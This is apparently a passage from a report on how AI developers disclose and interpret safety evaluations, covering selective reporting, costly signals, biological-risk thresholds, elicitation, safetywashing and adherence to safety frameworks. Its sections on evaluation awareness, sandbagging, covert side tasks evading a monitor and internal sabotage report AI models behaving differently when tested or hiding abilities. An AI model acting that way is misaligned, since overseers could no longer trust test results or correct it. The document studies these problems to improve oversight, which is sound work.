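When the probability that a company has results is 0.9, companies that hide theirs have an average quality of only 0.12, but readers assume 0.24 for every silent company because some have nothing to report. When the probability is 0.5, readers assume 0.41, which makes hiding more attractive. In both cases readers are right on average about silent companies, but they overrate those that hide results and underrate those that have none.

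How much a reader should infer from a missing result depends on the test. A model card that omits the score for a benchmark nearly every large developer runs invites suspicion. But outsiders will not notice a missing result if the company designed the test itself and never mentioned it.

Proof that a test took place can remove this doubt even if it includes no results. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a scheme in which outside evaluators working inside a company would announce only that a review had happened, its purpose and its dates. The announcement would tell the public nothing about the findings, as the paper objects, but if the company were free to publish them and did not, readers could reasonably suspect that they were unfavourable. Readers could infer much less if both sides had agreed beforehand to keep all findings private. The hashes that Anthropic published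 with its Mythos announcement have a similar effect, since people could notice if a promised document never appeared.

Bertomeu and colleagues treat Verrecchia's and Dye's explanations as versions of the same model, in which only the company knows its cost of disclosure. The model gives Verrecchia's result if the cost is fixed, and Dye's if the cost is randomly either zero or infinite. An infinite cost prevents a company from publishing, just as having no evidence does.

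### Choosing among several tests

AI companies run many tests and can choose which to publish. Suppose a safe model passes a certain kind of test 95% of the time and an unsafe model passes 30% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a test result multiplies the odds that the model is safe by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that result if the model is safe divided by its probability if the model is unsafe. If the company names one test in advance and the model passes, the ratio is 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2. A reader who began with even odds should now think the model is 76% likely to be safe. A failure would have divided the odds by 14.

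If the company runs ten independent tests and publishes only the best result, a safe model will almost certainly pass at least one. An unsafe model with a 30% chance of passing each test fails all ten with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, so the company can publish a pass for it 97.2% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 1.03, which makes the published pass very weak evidence that the model is safe.

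| Tests run, with only the best published | Likelihood ratio of a published pass | Probability that the model is safe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.17 | 76% |
| 2 | 1.96 | 66% |
| 3 | 1.52 | 60% |
| 5 | 1.20 | 55% |
| 10 | 1.03 | 51% |

The published result looks the same in every row, so the reader also needs to know how many tests the company ran.

Omitting a few failures can badly mislead outsiders, even if the company publishes most of its results. If a model passes seven tests and fails three, the seven passes alone multiply the odds that it is safe by about 3,200. The three failures divide those odds by about 2,700, so the full record multiplies them by only 1.16. A company that published only the passes would make this weak evidence look very strong.

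These figures assume that the tests are independent. Ten nearly identical tests would tend to give the same result, which would leave the company less to choose from. But a company can also choose among different software, graders and numbers of attempts, and those choices would not appear in a list of tests. The choice of software alone greatly changed GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

Outsiders often do not know how many results exist. Jiang gives the example of a hedge fund that trades with its own money before it seeks investors. Because investors do not know when the trading began, the manager can drop early losses and show only recent returns. Even a long record does not rule out a worse period before it. An AI company that tests several versions of a model and reports only on the last is in a similar position, though it can reasonably justify this because the last version is the one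 people will use.

A report that includes bad news may still be incomplete. In Jiang's model, the manager sometimes discloses early losses that would have been easy to omit, but disclosing them does not change what investors do. Jiang also describes a 2011 model by Wioletta Dziuda in which senders include some unfavourable evidence so that readers will mistake them for honest senders, who omit nothing. The four unwelcome headline findings in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card are useful, but they do not show that OpenAI published everything. Companies also have more respectable reasons to disclose bad news. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for being forthcoming or may fear lawsuits if they delay. Bertomeu and colleagues found a substantial amount of bad news in companies' earnings forecasts, which the classic models cannot explain.

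Naming tests in advance makes it harder for a company to publish results selectively. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) reviews how developers report tests for chemical and biological dangers. It urges them to publish in advance an indicative set of evidence that would point to substantially higher risk than expected. Because the set is only indicative, testers could still follow up on surprises.

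Even if a company fixes its test in advance, it could choose one that is too easy. If an unsafe model passed 90% of the time, a safe model might be only 1.06 times as likely to pass. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses this kind of problem as "safetywashing", in which an organisation satisfies formal measures that do little for safety. It proposes, among other things, making a model's card, usage policy and licence agree with one another, on the theory that selective disclosure is harder to keep up across all three. This would help expose contradictions, but a company could omit a failed test from all three documents without creating one.

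### Which actions are costly to fake

Outsiders can also learn from what a company does. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained how an action can reveal something that others cannot observe directly. His example was education. Suppose productive workers are worth 2 to an employer and other workers are worth 1, but employers cannot tell them apart. Each unit of education costs a productive worker 0.5 and an unproductive worker 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, productive workers will get the education because it costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1. Unproductive workers will not, because it would cost them 1.5. Employers can then treat education as a signal of productivity, even if it teaches nothing useful.

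An expensive action therefore works as a signal only if it is more expensive for those who would fake it. Rosenstock (2023) applies this reasoning to AI developers in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* and argues that a statement of ethical commitment cannot work as a signal on its own, because a careless company can publish the same statement as a careful one. However, a company that sends costly signals may not be able to keep up with its competitors.

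The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a report on such signals in 2023. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* draws on research in international relations, a field in which, as *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* points out, a lack of credible signals can lead to war. CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to follow through. It distinguishes four mechanisms:

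| Mechanism | When the sender pays | One of CSET's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | A promise to test and evaluate AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, though it may recover the money later | Investment in more interpretable models |

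Some items in the table don't meet Spence's condition. A testing laboratory costs a careless company about as much as it costs a careful one, so spending the money mainly shows that the company is rich. A long system card has the same weakness. A promise to test is more informative if people can tell when the company breaks it.

Withholding a model from sale, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is a weaker signal than the lost revenue makes it appear. The cost was partly what CSET calls reducible, because partners would eventually pay for access and Anthropic soon put a similar model on general sale. A company with a poor product would also lose less by holding it back, which is the reverse of what Spence's condition requires.

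The repairs that followed are harder for Anthropic to fake, because the browser maker Mozilla had to confirm the problems and fix them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Security expert*, Mozilla found and fixed 271 problems in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The repairs are evidence of the model's ability, but they are little evidence of how carefully Anthropic manages its risks.

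A public commitment to a particular test comes closer to what Spence described. Suppose a company names the test and the pass mark before it knows the result, and must publish the outcome. It gains *G* if the model passes and loses *L* if the model fails. With the pass rates used earlier, a company with a safe model expects 0.95*G* − 0.05*L*, and a company with an unsafe one expects 0.3*G* − 0.7*L*. The commitment is worthwhile only for the company with the safe model when *L* is between about 0.43 and 19 times *G*. This range is wide, so the penalty does not have to be set precisely, but there must be one, and a company that could quietly drop a failed test would face none. The calculation also assumes that the company has a good idea of whether its model is safe. A careless company that sincerely believed its model was safe would make the same commitment.

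A company with something to hide also takes a greater risk when it gives outsiders access and the right to publish what they find. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an arrangement in which the company has a limited time to point out factual errors and request redactions, while the evaluators keep editorial control. How informative this arrangement is depends on how much the evaluators can see.

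### How people respond to disclosure

Unraveling depends on readers being suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people are suspicious in a simple laboratory game. A sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then chose an action. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what was withheld, at least without repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would act, and how much senders withheld was strongly related to those predictions.

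If enough readers are too trusting, companies benefit from hiding bad results even when publishing is free and everyone knows that the company ran the test. Suppose that quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that half of readers assume a silent company is average, at 0.5, while the other half work out the true average of silent companies. Companies will then hide results below one third, because readers' average estimate of a silent company is one third, twice the true average of one sixth. Readers of system cards seldom find out what a company withheld, so they get little feedback that might make them more suspicious.

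In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) studied a different problem, in which people see some of the relevant information about every product. They asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each, judging whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned 30 coins for a correct answer. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The ten systems changed after every decision, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

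Erlei and colleagues varied how many of the ten systems were bad (three, six or nine) and what participants could see. With no disclosure, participants saw only the systems' names. With partial disclosure, they also saw an accuracy score from testing. All good systems had high scores, but so did a third of the bad ones, despite their poor underlying data. With full disclosure, participants also saw the quality of the data and could identify a good system with certainty. The researchers tried full disclosure only with nine bad systems, as a benchmark.

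| Bad systems out of ten | Chance that a system with a high score is good | Extra coins per ten decisions from partial disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 87.5% | 36.4 |
| 6 | 67% | 23.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 8.0 (not statistically significant) |

Partial disclosure did not significantly change how often people delegated, but it helped them avoid bad systems when they did. With three bad systems, this led to a little more than one extra correct answer in ten. The benefit shrank as bad systems became more common, partly because a high score was then weaker evidence that a system was good. Likewise, a favourable result in a system card should reassure a reader less if many unsafe models could have obtained it.

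Participants without disclosure learned little from experience, although they found out after every decision whether the answer was correct. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were three and underestimated it when there were six or nine. Even with full disclosure, participants delegated only 57.7% of their decisions and earned an average of 147 coins less than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that overconfidence, a wish to stay in control, or lingering distrust of AI may explain this.

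The experiment tests whether people can use an imperfect score, but the researchers set the scores, so no seller could choose which to reveal. Participants also bore the consequences of their own mistakes, whereas an unsafe AI model may harm people who never chose to use it. Some evidence from markets where sellers do choose appears in Erlei and colleagues' review of earlier research. When nutrition labels were voluntary, makers of healthier foods tended to use them and makers of less healthy foods often did not. Mandatory labels changed what people bought. However, compulsory reporting can also distort behavior. Public report cards for healthcare providers influenced patients' choices, but they also led providers to select patients by risk, which can improve a provider's score without improving its care.

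## How a test result becomes a claim that a model is safe

Readers could disagree about whether a model was safe even if the company published every test it ran. A score becomes a safety claim only after the company decides which harm to test for, which task will represent that harm, and what score would be alarming. These decisions can bias the conclusion, and readers can account for them only if the company's report describes them.

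| Step | What the company chooses | How the choice can tilt the result | What the report must state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm scenario | Who causes the harm, and how | A narrow scenario leaves out other routes to the same harm | The attacker, the harm and the route |
| Task | A test that stands in for the scenario | A test that is easy to grade may miss the hardest part | A sample item, and why it bears on the scenario |
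| Model version | Which snapshot to test, with which safeguards | An early or heavily guarded version can look less dangerous | The exact version and the safeguards in force |
| Elicitation | Tools, time and prompts | Too little effort understates the model's ability | All of these, in enough detail to repeat the test |
| Scoring | Graders, and how many attempts count | One attempt gives a lower score than the best of ten | The scoring rule and the uncertainty |
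| Comparison | A threshold and a baseline | No score can cross a threshold that nobody has defined | A result that would have changed the conclusion |
| Claim | The wording | "We found no sign of it" can turn into "it cannot" | The company's confidence, and any dissent |
| Release decision | Safeguards and permitted users | Conditions may change after the report comes out | The conditions, and later changes to them |

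### Choosing the harm and the task

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2. In the system card, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

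The lower threshold, CB-1, concerns people with a basic technical background who want to make a known weapon. Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to help them significantly. The higher threshold, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's judgement on the previous version, describes CB-2 as the point at which a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need. A quiz about known pathogens would be a poor test for CB-2, because it would not show whether the model has the judgement of the rare experts the team lacks.

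Testing CB-2 directly would mean designing a weapon, so Anthropic needed a substitute. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's account of an exercise in which people used the model on research problems and submitted reports for grading. There were two scenarios, each with 16 participants, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths.

Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released seven weeks earlier. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 in the rare-earth scenario. But no report had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited papers that were only superficially relevant, overrated the novelty of small variations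 on existing work, and misjudged which technical details mattered.

Anthropic gave more weight to these weaknesses than to the time saved. This weighting fits the scenario, since a team short of expert judgement gains little from a model that also lacks it. But it also makes the claim depend on the graders' opinion of what is feasible.

### Benchmarks and laboratory trials

Companies also use benchmarks, which are much easier to repeat. Different measures can make the same progress look larger or smaller. Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a protein design benchmark on which the new model scored 85.1%, compared with 82.6% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. That gain looks small, but the graders' estimate of the working time saved had risen by 79%.

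A high benchmark score does not establish that a model can help someone in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with AI models or with only the internet. The tasks were modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In cell culture, for example, 69% succeeded compared with 55%, though chance could explain the difference.

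The trial is good evidence against a large effect on novices, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. By a standard calculation, a trial with groups of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the completion rate from 6.6% to about 22%, but less than a 30% chance of detecting a doubling.

Companies' own trials have been smaller and have involved only written work. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven AI companies, of which only Anthropic had reported any trials. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

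Hong and colleagues measured what people achieved without AI, whereas graders and participants in the Mythos 5.2 exercise only estimated the time saved. People who have just used a helpful tool may misjudge how they would have managed without it. But the randomised trial by Hong and colleagues cannot settle the CB-2 question either, because its participants were novices using models more than a year older than Mythos 5.2. Hong and colleagues ran the trial in the summer of 2025 and published it in February 2026. Anthropic released three leading models between September 1 and November 9, 2026, so a trial that takes this long could not inform each release.

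### Running and scoring the test

Evaluators often receive a model before the company has finished it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 to assess its ability to do AI research, and completed its observations on September 23, 47 days before the release. Later training can add abilities or change behaviour, so a result for a snapshot applies to the released model only if the two are similar.

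A test result also depends on which safeguards are on. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a position paper from the research group FAR.AI, argues that companies should report results both with and without safeguards, because either alone can mislead. Suppose that two models each give dangerous help in 1% of attempts with their safeguards on. One may lack the knowledge to help, while the other may have it but usually refuse. If someone bypasses the safeguards, only the second model becomes much more dangerous. But a result without safeguards overstates the danger to the public if the safeguards work well. The paper found that companies rarely evaluated models both ways.

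A low score can also reflect both a lack of skill and an unwillingness to try. On its Transparency Hub, a site that summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) reports testing whether models could carry out a harmful side task without an automated monitor catching them. With its reasoning hidden from the monitor, the small model Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time on one test, compared with 49% for Opus 5.5, partly because Haiku often declined to try. A reader who took the 6% as a measure of skill would underestimate what Haiku could do if someone trained it to comply.

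Poor elicitation has a similar effect. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects examples from companies' reports. On part of a benchmark of AI research tasks, Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 in the company's own test, although METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman thought it should have explained why. Outside researchers also repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's model still lacked dangerous abilities, but the company's tests had not ruled them out. Stein-Perlman calls these examples cherry-picked, since companies publish too little for a systematic survey.

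*Review of the CB risk determination* raises the same concern about one of Anthropic's automated biology tests for Mythos 5.1, in which the model had to design RNA sequences. The model had two hours of tool use and an allowance of one million tokens, worth about $50, while human participants had two to three hours. Counting researchers' pay, the reviewers estimated that the humans had received 2 to 10 times the resources. They asked Anthropic to raise the token allowance or show how the score changed with it. A score that was still rising as the allowance grew would suggest that the test had not found the model's limit.

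The number of attempts allowed can affect a test score more than the choice of model does. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on an AI research test, then recalculated it to allow several attempts, which raised it to about 0.72. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if a model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. If attempts are independent, such a model has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing under that rule. Allowing several attempts suits tests of dangerous abilities because an attacker can also try repeatedly and keep the best answer, provided the attacker can recognise it.

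The answer format can also hide progress. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* describes how OpenAI tested its model o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can help with faulty laboratory procedures. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. The test's maker, SecureBio, later tested both models on a harder version that required them to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed the format it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, but readers of OpenAI's report would have missed o3's improvement in virology.

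### Comparing the result with a threshold

Stein-Perlman mainly complains that companies seldom explain why their scores indicate safety. In spring 2025, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. o3 matched or substantially beat human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and did well on the fourth. OpenAI did not say what further result would have led it to conclude that the model could already give novices this help. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet consistently help people through the key stages of making a weapon, but it published only six multiple-choice scores and no comparison with people. *What do model reports say* later made that comparison and found that Gemini beat human experts on three of the tests and might have matched them on the other three.

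One reader replied to Stein-Perlman that very high pass marks are reasonable, because benchmarks do not test long-term memory or continued learning, which real projects require. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues supports the view that benchmark scores can exaggerate how much a model helps in practice. But a company that relies on this argument still needs to say which other evidence would persuade it that a model is dangerous, because otherwise no benchmark result can count against its claim that the model is safe.

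The same gap appears in the CB-2 judgement. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross the threshold, but asks what higher number would have. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic would have decided differently if reports had scored 5 out of 10 for feasibility, or if the estimated saving had been 30 days. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden change, since each model's results are only a modest improvement on the last.

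Anthropic often bases its judgment of one model on its judgment of another. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2. The Transparency Hub places Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 below the CB-2 threshold because they are less capable than models already judged below it. Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Haiku's biology abilities because the model was not among the most advanced.

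This saves expensive work, and it is sound if the weaker model is in fact weaker in the relevant respect. On one part of the RNA test, however, Haiku predicted the properties of sequences better than Mythos 5.1 did, though it struggled to use those predictions to design new ones. An error about the first model would also carry over to every later model judged by comparison with it. Modest increases can also add up. If the estimated saving of 15 days grew by 79% with each of the next three models, it would reach about 85 days, even though none had made a larger jump than Mythos 5.2.

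Companies can also revise the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its framework. Two judgements of "below CB-2" made under different definitions are not directly comparable, though the new definition may well be better.

### The claim and the release decision

Small differences in wording can change a claim. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of its card for Mythos 5, which had described alignment risk as "low" while the body of the card called it "very low". In August, Anthropic raised its estimate to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain. Readers who had seen only the uncorrected summary would not have known that the estimate had risen.

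Outside agreement with a claim can also be weaker than it sounds. Mowshowitz endorsed the CB-2 judgement on Mythos 5.2, and *Review of the CB risk determination* endorsed the one on Mythos 5.1, but both worked from the evidence that Anthropic had published. The review pointed out that the Mythos 5.1 judgement relied heavily on subjective grading, possibly by fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons. Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks.

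The release decision depends on more than the threshold. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 all fall between CB-1 and CB-2, but Anthropic gave Opus broader safeguards that also limit some legitimate biology research. For the 5.2 release, it kept strong safeguards on Fable, the public version, and vetted the organisations that could use Mythos. These precautions reduce the harm if the capability judgement is wrong, but mainly for Fable, since Mythos users have fewer restrictions.

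Safeguards may change after the report appears. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic had cut the earlier model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, but continued to bar work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology. The change may have reduced safety only slightly if most of the blocked requests were harmless. But anyone relying on the launch report's safeguard results would need to know whether Anthropic had repeated the tests after the change.

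### What reports leave out

*What do model reports say* checked the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. For most tests, two analysts independently judged whether the report met each criterion. All three authors then settled disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment. They chose reports that were among the most detailed at the time, so typical reports were probably worse.

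The analysts found that companies had fully met 8 of 23 criteria and partly met another 8, taking the best example of each practice from any of the three reports. For any single test, however, Anthropic met or partly met at most 11 of 23 criteria, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Many of these gaps would be easy to fix, because one company often omitted what another had published. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the opposite.

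No report met the remaining seven criteria, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full, and stating what evidence would overturn the company's conclusion. Anthropic's report, for example, included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons but did not show whether they tested simple facts or planning. The comparison covers only what companies disclosed, so a badly designed test can meet every criterion, and a careful test can fall short if the company described it poorly.

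Companies have good reasons to withhold some test questions, because published questions could help attackers or end up in training data. STREAM gives a company credit for sensitive details it withholds if a third party vouches for them. A company can also publish one example with the dangerous parts removed, as OpenAI has done. FAR.AI's paper proposes that companies give approved government bodies their test results with and without safeguards, and meet minimum standards for what they tell the public.

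A company has good reason to omit the recipe for a pathogen, which would be dangerous to publish. But stating how many attempts a model had, or what feasibility score would have changed the conclusion, would usually reveal nothing useful to an attacker. A company might worry that publishing a pass mark would limit its ability to respond to new evidence, but it could depart from the mark and explain why.

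### Safetywashing

A company can report a test accurately and still mislead readers if the test measures something other than safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues examined whether scores on safety benchmarks simply rise as models become more capable. If so, a company could present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety, which they call "safetywashing".

They collected many models' scores on standard capability benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge and mathematics, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores that best accounts for the differences between models. This gave each model a single capability score. Finally, for each safety benchmark, they calculated how closely the ranking of models by safety matched their ranking by capability. For *n* models without ties, the rank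 correlation is

*ρ* = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1 and opposite rankings give −1. With five models, swapping two neighbours in one ranking gives 0.9.

Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, each had a correlation of about 0.8 with capability. If a new model scores better on either test, the improvement is therefore largely to be expected from its greater capability. On a test of knowledge useful in making weapons, capability had a strong negative correlation with safety, because more capable models knew more. Other measures, including some that test how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, were much more weakly correlated with capability.

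A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with capability. A medical model that makes fewer mistakes is safer for patients, whatever the reason. But the scores give little evidence of whether the company's safety work did anything beyond making the model more capable. To address this, a report could compare the model's safety score with the score that its capability alone would predict.

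Some of the same researchers later developed MASK, which measures honesty separately from knowledge. It first finds out what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts those beliefs under pressure. In their 2025 results, larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Anthropic's results fit this pattern. Sonnet 5.5 kept to its beliefs more often than the more capable Opus 5.5, but less often than the older Sonnet 5. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but this ordering would be hard to explain if MASK only measured capability.

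### Evaluation awareness

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have been convinced, and the suspicion may not have changed its behaviour, but testers had few cases in which to see what it does without that suspicion.

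Suppose that a model misbehaves at a rate *m* when it does not suspect a test and at a rate *r* × *m* when it does. If it suspects a test in a share *a* of cases, the testers observe a rate of

*m* × (1 − *a* + *a* × *r*).

With *a* at 0.96, the possible error depends almost entirely on *r*:

| Effect of suspicion on misbehaviour | *r* | Rate without suspicion, compared with the observed rate |
|---|---|---|
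| None | 1 | The same |
| Halves it | 0.5 | 1.9 times as high |
| Prevents it | 0 | 25 times as high |

The gap between tests and ordinary use would be smaller if the model also suspected tests in ordinary use. Testers can estimate *r* by changing how much the model suspects a test while keeping the task the same. Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). Models acted covertly less often when their reasoning treated the situation as an alignment test than when it did not, so *r* was below 1 for those models. A company that reports only how often its model mentions tests omits *r*, which is more important. Models may also suspect a test without writing it down, so the reported share *a* is likely to be a minimum.

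In tests of dangerous ability, the corresponding worry is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. A model that recognised a biology evaluation could hide what it knew to stay below a threshold. Anthropic's August risk report includes separate arguments that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the company can probably limit the harm from sandbagging. It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more widespread than the company believes. The Mythos 5.2 biology exercise is partly protected against sandbagging because participants worked with the model on research projects and could notice suspiciously poor answers, though only those they had the expertise to recognise.

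### Risks before release

A company's staff may have used a model for weeks before its system card appears. Anthropic said in its Mythos 5.2 launch announcement that the model had helped its engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. A system card published on launch day can still inform readers about risks from outsiders, such as a customer seeking help with a weapon, before most people gain access. But the risks from internal use, such as a model sabotaging the company's code or speeding up the development of its successor, begin before the card is published.

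In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through internal use than through external use. It also describes a review that models undergo before internal deployment. That review may catch problems in time, but the public cannot examine it when it takes place.

Risk reports can cover some unreleased models because companies need not tie the reports to a launch. Anthropic's August report describes its coverage of unreleased models and discusses one called "Model 2". If a company starts using a model internally soon after such a report, months may still pass before the next one. Companies could publish a short assessment whenever internal use begins, though this would reveal their progress to competitors.

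Periodic reports can also reveal failures outside the public product. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in August. For 11 months, the automated filters that should catch requests for help with biological weapons had not covered contractors' conversations with its models. Anthropic downgraded the verdict from its February report. The February assessment went wrong at the last step of the chain, because even an accurate test of how well a filter works does not show whether the filter is switched on.

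## Whether companies follow the safety frameworks they publish

A company that adopts a safety framework decides before it runs a test what it will do if the result is bad. This helps only if the company keeps to that decision when it gets a bad result shortly before a launch. In 2025 and 2026, critics accused four leading developers of failing to do so. xAI released a model that exceeded the limit xAI had set, OpenAI and Google disagreed with critics about what their rules required, and Anthropic changed its rules.

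### How self-governance should work

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) followed a typical procedure, pairing each threshold with a set of safeguards. For example, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon, Anthropic had to protect it against misuse and against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic called these safeguards AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

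Staff first ran quick tests to see whether a new model was notably more capable than the last one they had examined fully. They looked for either a gain equivalent to using four times as much computing power in training, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. If they found either, they mapped the ways someone could cause harm, tested the model without its safety training, and estimated how much it might improve before the next round. They then wrote a report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. Those two made the decision and shared it with the board before going ahead.

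Unless staff could show that the model was well below the threshold, Anthropic had to treat it as having crossed the threshold. If the ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, the company had to find interim measures that gave the same protection or, failing that, withdraw or delete the model. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

Both decision-makers worked for Anthropic, and one was also responsible for its commercial success. The Responsible Scaling Officer also decided what the policy meant when its wording was unclear. Other companies have similar arrangements. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results, but the company's leaders can override it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends removing that power. The institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop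 a release against executives' wishes.

Companies sometimes report their own lapses. In October 2024, Anthropic listed several failures to follow its first safety policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had run some tests without basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. It judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk. Outsiders would have struggled to discover most of them, so Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list. But it responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes the tests worse.

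### OpenAI and the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as High in cybersecurity. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of launching the model without those safeguards.

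Gallagher, who presents the group's case, points to two passages in the model's system card. OpenAI wrote in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", and acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI said the framework required the extra safeguards only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording ambiguous. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

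Several outsiders thought the wording was unambiguous, including Mowshowitz and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the top scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch.

OpenAI's defence has a weakness even if its reading of the rule is right. The company admits that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, yet it skipped the safeguards based on inconclusive tests. Under a policy like Anthropic's version 2.2, the same doubt would have been a reason to apply the safeguards. OpenAI also published its interpretation in the document that accompanied the model, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had always read the rule that way. California's attorney general, who can enforce such frameworks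 under a state law, would not say whether an investigation was under way.

OpenAI does not always choose the convenient reading, as it showed later in 2026 when it paused internal work over GPT-6 Astra.

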